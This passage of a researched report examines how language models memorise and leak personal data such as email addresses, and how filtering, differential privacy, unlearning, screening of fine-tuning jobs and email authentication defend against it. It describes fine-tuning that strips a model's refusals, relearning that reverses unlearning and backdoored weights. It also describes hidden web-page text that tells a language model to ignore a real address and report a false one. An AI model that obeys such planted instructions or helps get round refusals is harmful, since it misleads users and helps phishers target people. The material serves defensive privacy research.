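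Large language models find more personal data than pattern rules do, but running one over a whole pre-training collection is expensive. Subramani and colleagues say that most developers of these collections have largely ignored personal data, and that those who filter it tend to use pattern rules because of this expense. A small detector like Privacy Filter may make model-based detection affordable at that scale.

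### What an imperfect filter achieves

A detector that missed 2% of the roughly 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile would leave about 250,000 in place. This may be less harmful than it sounds if the misses are random. Of 100 copies of an address in varied text, about two would remain, and models rarely memorise an address from two copies. Systematic misses are more dangerous, because a detector that fails on the layout of one forum's signatures would leave every copy of Dana's address in the data.

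Partial filtering can also help the people whose details it misses. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on the same text, with increasing numbers of email addresses in it. The model trained with all the addresses leaked 283 of them, while the model trained with half leaked 57. Some of that difference arises because the first model had more addresses to leak. But adding addresses also increased leakage of the tenth that were in every model's training data, raising the number extracted from that group by a factor of up to about 7.5.

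An alternative to deleting personal data is to keep it in the training text without training the model to predict it. *Surprise Masking* (2026) tests this on code that contains personal data. The method selects tokens that may be private, using the probabilities that a reference model assigns to them. Training then ignores the new model's errors on those tokens but keeps them as context for the surrounding text. This avoids gaps in the text, but the method can still select the wrong tokens.

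### What developers say they do

Developers' documents describe these filters only briefly. *Apertus* (2025), which covers an open Swiss model, is fairly specific. The model's developers used pattern rules to replace email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. That list does not include names, phone numbers or home addresses, so the model could still learn to link a person with a phone number.

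Google says in *VaultGemma* that it filtered out "certain personal information or other sensitive data", using the same methods as for its Gemma 2 models. It does not say which kinds of information it removed or how much the filter missed. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own privacy work, and suggests that other developers build Privacy Filter into their training pipelines. It does not say whether it runs the training text for its GPT models through the filter, and it warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity. An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents how likely it is that Dana's address reached a commercial model.

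### How differential privacy works

Masking works only if software recognises personal data. Differential privacy does not depend on that, because it limits how much a model can learn from any one record, whatever the record contains. Let *D* be a set of training records, and let *D′* be the same set with one record removed. Let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *S* be any set of possible finished models. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*,

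$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

For example, let *S* be the set of models that answer a certain question with dw1974k@corrowpumps.example. Suppose that training without one web page has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing such a model. With ε = 2, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so adding the page can raise the chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ. Someone who sees the model therefore learns very little about whether the page was in its training text.

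The guarantee gives less protection to an address that can be guessed. If a model trained without the page had a 10% chance of answering dana.whitlock@corrowpumps.example, because the address follows the company's usual format, training with the page could raise that chance to at most 74%. But an attacker could also guess that address from the format, without using the model.

To achieve the guarantee, the training software works out how each record would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no record can have a large effect, then adds up the changes and mixes in random noise. The noise mostly hides a string that appears in one record, but the model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands.

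### Why repetition weakens the guarantee

The guarantee covers one record, but Dana may appear in many. To see the effect, remove the records that contain her address one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If her address is in *k* records, and $D_k$ is the dataset without any of them, the combined limit is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_k) \in S] + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)$$

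The table applies this to the address with a one-in-a-billion chance, using ε = 2 and the δ Google reports for VaultGemma, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Records containing the address | Factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 56 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,026 | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |

With eleven records, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. This is the worst case, and a real model would probably leak far less. Still, the formal protection is weakest for people whose details appear many times, and models are most likely to memorise those details.

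Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that differential privacy protects people who contribute records better than the people those records describe. If ten colleagues each mention Dana's illness in an email, differential privacy can hide whether any one of them wrote about it, while the model still learns that she is ill. A developer could extend the privacy guarantee to whole groups of records that mention the same person, but this requires identifying those records and adding much more noise.

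### An early test of masking and differential privacy

Lukas and colleagues also compared the two defences in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court judgments, Enron emails and reviews of health services, with ε = 8 for the differentially private versions. For masking, they blanked out every detail that their detector found. The table shows their results for one of the larger models on the judgments.

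| Test | No protection | Differential privacy | Masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted without knowing the text | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing detail restored from the text around it | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right detail picked from about 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in new text, and both defences increased it. Much of the increase under masking is expected, because a model that never saw names cannot predict them. When the researchers masked the personal details in the unprotected model's output, its perplexity was also 14.

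Masking's perfect result in this table comes from a test that favoured it. Lukas and colleagues used the same detector to mask the training text and to look for leaks. If the detector missed an unusual name in the training text, it would probably miss that name in the model's output too, and the leak would not count. They acknowledge this and conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leakage.

On the Enron emails, the differentially private model never produced a real phone number. It produced some real email addresses, but these usually resembled the owner's name, so it may have guessed them. The protected models never output a detail that appeared only once in the training data. For details that appeared more often, where the formal guarantee is weak, protection still cut leakage to about a tenth.

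### VaultGemma and the cost of the guarantee

Those experiments applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning. A model protected this way may already have memorised addresses in pre-training, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling it private can create a false sense of security. Google therefore trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, using the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for the largest Gemma 2 model. VaultGemma has one billion parameters and was the largest open-weight model trained this way when Google released it in 2025.

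The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 700 to 800 words of English. A long document can fill several sequences, and if a document enters the mixture seven times, the guarantee treats each copy separately. Even a person who appears on a single page may therefore have weaker protection than ε ≤ 2.

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its answer with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even approximately, while every other Gemma model reproduced some. This is good evidence about long passages but weaker evidence about contact details, because a correct email address inside an otherwise wrong answer would not count as a match.

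The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 51.8% on a test of school science questions, compared with 71.3% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On general knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The large drop in general knowledge is expected, because obscure facts, like private addresses, appear in few training records, and the noise makes such rare information hard to learn.

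Training this way also requires very large batches of text, about 518,000 sequences per step in this case, so that the useful patterns stand out from the noise. Google found that it could accurately predict the results of such training from smaller experiments, which should make larger private models easier to plan. But a company selling the most capable assistant it can build has a strong reason not to accept losses like these.

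### Removing data from a finished model

If Dana asks a developer to delete her address, the cleanest method is to remove it from the training text and train the model again. That is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning adjusts the existing model instead, usually by training it towards two goals at once:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's weights. The first term is small when the model can no longer produce the chosen data, and the second is small when the model still does well on other text. γ sets the balance between them. If γ is too low, the model loses unrelated abilities, and if γ is too high, the data may remain.

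Direct editing tries to find the parts of the network that contribute most to a private item and change only those. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 method, DEPN, that looks for such "privacy neurons". It also cites later work on a "privacy seesaw", in which protecting some people's information makes other people's easier to extract.

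Fine-tuning may bring back an address that a model stopped giving after unlearning, just as it may bring back one forgotten in the ordinary way. This could happen whether an attacker fine-tunes the model or a customer is only adapting it for other work. A fair test of unlearning therefore has to include fine-tuning the model afterwards and then prompting it for the address again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, ran tests of this kind and proposed a more durable method. During unlearning, the method also shows the model examples from an unrelated task, such as school mathematics, and adds a penalty that steers the model towards weights that training on this task would change little. They hope that later fine-tuning on other subjects will also leave the unlearning intact.

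The main test used questions about biological hazards and scored each model by the share it got wrong. The original model scored 0.36. A standard unlearning method raised this to 0.68, but the average fell to 0.42 after fine-tuning on six unrelated tasks, one at a time. With the added penalty, the average after fine-tuning was 0.65. On another model, the method with the penalty took about two hours, compared with 15 minutes for a standard method. A rival method with similar results took more than five days.

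A test on news articles is closer to the problem of memorised addresses because it measured word-for-word recall. Standard unlearning cut the recall score from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning the model on unrelated pronoun puzzles then brought it back to 57.3. With the new method, the score stayed at zero.

The method was less successful when the fine-tuning examples came from the material that the model was supposed to forget. Sixty such examples completely reversed the unlearning done by the standard method, taking its score from 0.68 to 0.36. With the penalty, the score fell to 0.54. An attacker who knows some genuine pairs of names and addresses could try fine-tuning on them in the same way. *Sleeping Secrets* did not test this attack on its unlearned model. Wang and colleagues did not test their method on contact details, so it is uncertain how well it would protect them.

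### When one person's removal exposes another

Even complete retraining can cause a model to reveal other personal data. After extracting addresses from one of their fine-tuned models, Borkar and colleagues deleted those addresses from the training text, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared, but the model now output some that it had not output before. The researchers had to repeat the process four times before no new addresses appeared.

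Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs do not seem to explain this. The researchers trained five more models on the unchanged text, and in every comparison these models revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained with deletions.

The newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking from the first model, which gave them higher probabilities than addresses that never leaked. Removing the most strongly memorised addresses apparently exposed the next most strongly memorised ones. If Dana's address is removed from the training text, the model may reveal a colleague's similar address instead.

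Removing data can still help. Each round removed the addresses that had leaked, until the prompts found none, though different prompts might have found addresses that these missed. In the same study, models trained with fewer addresses leaked fewer overall. But a developer who honours a deletion request should test the new model for everybody's details, including those of people who never complained.

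### Fine-tuning on private records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned model memorises names that appear only in the text it reads, and not in the answers it learns to write. Their largest real dataset contained 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They trained the model to write a follow-up plan for each patient, using example plans with the names masked.

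The researchers then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted correct answers. They compared several protections, including differential privacy, unlearning and preference training. They applied unlearning to a separate set of names. In preference training, the model saw a masked and an unmasked version of the same passage and learned to favour the masked one. The table gives averages over three to five runs, except the first row, which is a single test.

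| Model (Llama 3.2, one billion parameters) | Correct names | Different names among them | Quality of follow-up plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| With differential privacy | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.70 |
| With unlearning afterwards | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.70 |
| With preference training afterwards | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.72 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best protection removed only about 40% of the direct memorisation, but the first row suggests a more favourable reading. The hospital's records are private, so the original model had almost certainly never seen them, yet it got 25 names right. Those must be guesses, which is plausible for common German names when the first letter is given. Differential privacy reduced the count almost to that level, so it may have removed most of the memorisation.

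For the same reason, the evidence that the model memorised names is fairly weak. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers but not the number of different names. The count also varied widely between runs, from 29 to 91. More elaborate prompts produced tens of thousands of matches with names somewhere in the records, but they produced about as many from the model that had not been trained on the records. Fine-tuning did make the model assign higher probabilities to the correct names, which is some evidence of an effect. The researchers used QLoRA, the low-memory form of fine-tuning that leaked nothing in the tests by Rashid and colleagues, so full fine-tuning might leak more.

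Repetition mattered less here than in the audits of pre-trained models. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times as large. A header has little to do with a follow-up plan, so learning from it may have done little to improve the model's predictions.

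Adding a penalty for memorising names during fine-tuning backfired: the model then gave 6,841 correct answers covering 142 different names. The penalty required training directly on the names, which may have taught the model some of them.

The best choice also depended on the model's size. Differential privacy no longer helped on a version with eight billion parameters, which gave 50 correct names, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning. Preference training cut the count to 3 and slightly lowered the quality of the plans. But the original model had given 83, mostly or entirely by guessing, so preference training must have taught the model to avoid writing names in general. That resembles refusal training, which a little further fine-tuning can undo. A company that relies on preference training should keep the finished model's weights private and control who can fine-tune it.

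## Defences by model providers, hosting platforms and recipients

If a model has memorised Dana Whitlock's address, its provider can still make the address hard to extract by training the model to refuse requests for it, checking answers before customers see them, and restricting fine-tuning. These measures do not stop a phisher who has downloaded the model's weights or found the address on a website, so Dana also depends on her employer's defences.

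### Refusal training and output filters

Refusal training often blocks misuse by ordinary users, as it did in Sherman's test of four assistants. But the tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so fine-tuning can weaken it. If a customer trains a model on examples in which it answers every question, the training favours answering over refusing, even on subjects the examples don't cover.

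Stanford HAI (2024) described an early experiment in which fine-tuning a model cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The model became more willing to respond to many kinds of harmful request that the researchers had not trained it on, including requests for malware. They concluded that fine-tuning had broadly removed the model's safeguards rather than taught it new behaviour.

An output filter is separate software that reads the model's answer and can block it before the customer sees it. Fine-tuning the model does not change the filter, which makes it a sturdier safeguard for a fine-tuning service. By default, Microsoft applies filters and blocklists to the OpenAI models it hosts to catch content including hateful, sexual or violent material.

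Personal data is harder to filter than violent content because whether an address is harmful depends on the context. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a contact list, for example, needs the addresses in the answer. A filter could allow any address that appears in the customer's own text or on a page the assistant has just looked up, and block the rest. This would stop many memorised addresses with little inconvenience to honest customers, who seldom need an address that may be invented or years out of date. The filter would still miss addresses written in a form it does not recognise.

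### What usage policies forbid

Providers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid scams and impersonation, as well as profiling people or distributing their private information without authorisation. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids fraud and collecting non-public contact details without permission.

These rules give the provider grounds to close a phisher's account, but they are less help in deciding which requests to refuse. Dana's work address may be on her employer's website, so asking for it doesn't necessarily break a rule about non-public details. The request is wrong because of the false invoice that follows, which the provider never sees.

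A rule also has little effect if nobody checks whether customers follow it. Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, the company may monitor customers' use and content, by software or by hand, but has no obligation to do so.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the best-known tests. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the self-serve platform on 7 May 2026. Since July, only customers that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start new fine-tuning jobs. They too will be unable to start jobs from 6 January 2027, although finished models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the model used in the Enron and *New York Times*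 tests, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

A newcomer therefore can't repeat those tests on OpenAI's self-serve platform without access to an established customer's account, perhaps through a stolen key. Independent researchers can't repeat them either, so it may never be clear how many of GPT-3.5's correct answers came from memorized training data.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that current customers could continue fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*), and it was still adding features to its service in April (Microsoft, 2026). Google Cloud provides guides to fine-tuning several Gemini models (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*) and open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

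Tinker also works with open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the service handles the computing infrastructure and supports a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. That is more than 50 times the size of the largest model in *Sleeping Secrets*. An attacker could therefore experiment on a large model without owning the hardware, but Thinking Machines could see the training file.

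### The controls that providers document

A provider can intervene before training, after training, or while the customer uses the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how OpenAI tests every finished model in 13 categories. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Two of the categories cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data that violates OpenAI's policies. It is unclear from the descriptions whether work email addresses count, so a model trained to output them might pass.

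Microsoft checks both the examples customers upload for fine-tuning and the finished model. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, none of which appear in a list of names and email addresses. Microsoft mentions privacy among the risks of fine-tuned models, but these checks do not cover it. The company keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model, which protects customers' confidential data but leaves less for an investigator to examine later.

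Google's instructions for Gemini include an automatic evaluation of the finished model, but customers choose whether to switch it on. An attacker would leave it off, so it cannot serve as a safeguard against misuse.

Providers can also verify their customers' identities. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations for government-issued identification before giving them access to some of its more advanced models. This makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, but it doesn't stop someone who uses an API key stolen from another company.

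Limiting the number of questions would do little by itself to stop address harvesting, because harvesters do not ask noticeably more questions than other customers. A provider could instead count how many different people each customer asks about. It would need to log the questions, though, and those logs would contain personal data that it has to protect.

### Screening uploads and restoring refusals

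After testing GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, Chen and colleagues proposed that providers of fine-tuning services strictly screen uploaded examples for signs of an attack on personal data. They also suggested repeating refusal training after each customer's fine-tuning, so that the customer would receive a model that again declined requests for personal data.

Screening suits this attack well because files that pair names with email addresses are unusual. A detector like Privacy Filter could find files full of addresses with little computation. A second check could then look at how the addresses are used, because customer service emails also contain many addresses, but usually in signatures rather than as answers to questions.

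Restoring refusals takes more work. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual method needs a lot of human labour, and a provider would have to repeat it for every job. It could also remove some abilities an honest customer paid for, such as looking up colleagues in a staff directory. A less laborious variant adds safety examples to the customer's training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) mentions this variant among earlier defences.

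Chen et al. and Egler et al. both report that researchers have circumvented the screening of uploaded examples. Egler et al. therefore tested a more thorough check, in which an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4 had access to the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model. The auditor investigated each fine-tuning job and scored its risk from 0 to 10. It examined eight harmful jobs based on earlier research and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

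With all its tools, the auditor flagged the harmful job in 56.2% of audits of harmful fine-tuning jobs, at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless ones. When it could only read the training file, the detection rate was 23.1%. Some false alarms occurred because the auditor detected weakened safeguards, which harmless fine-tuning can cause by accident.

These rates are uncertain. The five harmless jobs gave only 100 audits for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means a single false alarm. Removing the auditor's ability to run code cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2% at that rate, but the two versions were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%, when the threshold flagged 5% of the harmless audits. One or two unusual audits probably caused most of the difference at 1%. The harmful jobs were meant to produce models that give dangerous answers, so the auditor might be better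 or worse at spotting a file of addresses.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider runs one million fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If *m* is the number of malicious jobs, *h* the number of honest jobs, *d* the share of malicious jobs caught and *f* the share of honest jobs flagged, the chance that a flagged job is malicious is

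$$\Pr(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{dm}{dm + fh} = \frac{9.9}{9.9 + 9{,}999.9} \approx 0.1\%$$

There are therefore about 10 true alarms among 10,000 false ones. The table compares this result with those of two other detectors. One catches as many malicious jobs as Egler and colleagues' auditor did, and the other raises far fewer false alarms.

| Malicious jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms to review per malicious job found |
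|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,011 |
| 56.2% | 1% | 5.6 | 10,000 | 1,780 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 11 |

A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away 10,000 honest customers to stop ten attackers. Customers already complain about such refusals on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reports that a training file that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed the safety evaluations, and a reply says OpenAI had fixed the problem. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another user says OpenAI rejected harmless training data as unsafe without explaining why. These individual complaints are not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

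People could review the flagged jobs instead. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work. A large provider could afford that. Inattention is the greater problem, because a reviewer who sees about a thousand harmless files for every malicious one may start approving files without looking closely.

Reducing false alarms therefore helps reviewers much more than raising the detection rate. A second automatic check could do this. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 10 malicious jobs among 100 honest ones, which a person could review in a few days. In practice the same files will often fool both checks. Using different kinds of evidence, such as the age of the account and the questions the customer later asks, would help.

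The example also depends on how rare attacks are. If a thousand of the million jobs were malicious, about 9% of the alarms would be true. No provider appears to have published how many jobs are actually malicious. The 1% false-alarm rate may be an overestimate for a check that looks only for files pairing names with contact details, because so few legitimate files do that.

### Platforms that host downloadable models

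A site that hosts downloadable models cannot see what people do with them, so its main defence is vetting the models it offers. Vetting mostly protects people who download a model from a stranger and train it on private records. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft also checks selected models in its catalogue for backdoors and tampering before release.

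Scanning works best on code. The supply-chain attack that Li and colleagues tested relied on code supplied with the model, which a scanner or a careful reader might find. A company can also refuse to run any supplied code and download weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and cannot carry a program. Altered weights are harder to detect because they are numbers like any other model's. A tester would have to trigger the hidden behaviour, which in some altered models appears only after a particular instruction.

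Vetting does not stop someone from downloading a genuine model and fine-tuning it to recall addresses. The developer can only set terms for the model's use. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), anyone who downloads the company's model weights agrees to its terms. If they fine-tune the weights on the company's Tinker service, the service terms also apply, and the company may monitor the work. Once they move the weights to their own computer, the company must find out about a breach some other way.

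The same limit applies to the other measures described so far, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals and run it without a filter or screening. Defences that keep an address out of the weights therefore matter much more for open-weight models.

### Protecting details on a web page

Since web search is a better source of email addresses than a model's memory, people can also make their published details harder to collect. Liu and colleagues tested several ways to do this on 100 invented profiles. The page's owner can write "AT" and "DOT" instead of the symbols, put the address behind a link, replace the person's name in the address with a placeholder, or show the address as an image. The researchers also proposed adding text in the same colour as the background, so that visitors don't see it, telling a language model to ignore the real address and report a false one.

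The table gives the share of email addresses that attackers' tools extracted correctly. The language model is GPT-4, except where the address is an image, in which case it is a model that can read images. Pattern search is an ordinary program that looks for text formatted like an email address. The last column gives the best result from six methods, including these two.

| Protection | Language model | Pattern search | Most successful method |
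|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "AT" and "DOT" | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Address behind a link | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Placeholder for the name | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| Image | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hidden text with a false address | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| Hidden text and placeholder | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Traditional ways of disguising email addresses are still common. They stop simple programs but rarely stop a language model. Of the 100 professors whose pages Liu and colleagues collected, 34 replaced symbols with words and 34 used links, and GPT-4 extracted 97% and 100% of those addresses respectively. Hidden text misled GPT-4 every time but left the real address exposed to a pattern search. Only the combination of hidden text and a placeholder stopped all six methods.

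The protection is weaker against an attacker who expects it. Liu and colleagues adapted the extraction in several ways and conclude that the adaptations have limited effect, citing one that recovered 22% of addresses. But another in their full results recovered 48% of addresses and 36% of phone numbers. These tests used one of Google's older models. A model given a picture of the page instead of its text would not receive the hidden words.

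The method also depends on a flaw that developers are trying to fix. Hidden instructions can make an assistant act against its user, so developers train newer models to ignore them. Models that ignore them will report the real address. The method may harm honest visitors too. Liu and colleagues warn that screen readers, which blind people use, may read the hidden text aloud. A customer who asks an assistant for the company's address could get the false one.

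More simply, Corrow Pumps could publish a shared address for its accounts office and leave Dana's name off the page. An attacker could still write to the office, but would have to find out who works there from another source.

### Protections for the recipient

An employer can protect Dana without knowing how a phisher got her address, for example by using sender authentication, which lets a receiving mail system check whether a message came from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and those servers can add a digital signature to each message. The owner can also publish a rule, called DMARC, that asks other mail systems to reject messages that fail the checks. With these in place, an outsider can't easily send Dana a message that appears to come from her manager's exact address.

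Google began to require authentication from bulk senders in February 2024 and later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. This suggests that a large mail provider can get senders to adopt the checks, but it does not show how much phishing they prevented. Authentication does not stop a criminal who registers a domain that looks like a supplier's and authenticates it properly, or one who sends messages from a supplier's hijacked mailbox.

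Phishing-resistant sign-in protects Dana's account if she follows a link to a fake login page. With a passkey or a physical security key, her device holds a secret that it uses only for the real site's domain. The fake site has a different domain, so the device will not sign in there, and Dana has no code to type in by mistake.

In a 2019 study of attempts to take over Google accounts, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Security keys blocked all attacks of both kinds. People who choose security keys are probably more careful than most, but the keys don't rely on users being careful. A key does not help when the attacker uses the genuine page, as the Russian group in Anthropic's report did, so a company also has to limit which outside programs and devices its staff can approve.

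Neither measure stops a false invoice that asks Dana to pay a new bank account, because she never enters a password. The usual protection is to confirm new bank details through another channel before paying, such as by phoning the supplier. She should use a number already in Corrow's records, because the message may contain the attacker's number and an assistant may supply a wrong one, as Gemini did when it gave out Fernando's number.

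The FBI and other authorities recommend such checks, but no controlled trial appears to have measured how many losses they prevent. The main argument for them is that an attacker who controls only email can't answer the supplier's phone. The Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in early 2024 after an employee joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of his colleagues. The call was a second channel, but the criminals had chosen it and controlled it.

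### Erasure, correction and the law

European data protection law gives Dana the right to ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data about her and, in certain circumstances, to erase it. The company normally has a month to respond. It can easily delete her address from a stored copy of the training text. Whether it also has to do something about the model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data.

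Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that it does not, because the model's weights hold only statistical relationships between pieces of words. In that view, Dana's rights apply to the training text and to the model's answers, but not to the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in an opinion of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, both the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it and the likelihood that it would reveal such data in answer to questions must be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else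 is reasonably likely to use.

Under that test, a developer could not rely on refusals alone if somebody could remove them by fine-tuning the model for a few dollars and then extract addresses. But a regulator would have to separate memorised addresses from guesses, using a comparison like the one Luo and colleagues made. The Board also said that regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in some cases, the model itself.

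In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people concerned, but not for one that can't. That November, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. The case concerned copyright, but its reasoning makes it harder to argue that a model's weights can never contain a particular text. In the same month, the European Commission proposed changes to data protection law, including a narrower definition of personal data along the lines of the September ruling.

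A provider may respond to a request about personal data by filtering the model's answers. According to a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in April 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers about him. Such a block works whether the model memorised the detail or made it up, so it could help Fernando even if his number was never in the training text. However, the block does not change the model's weights and has no effect on copies of an open-weight model.

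Since January 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. Another Californian law lets residents use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The second law may matter more to someone worried about phishing, because brokers are usually a better source of personal details than language models.
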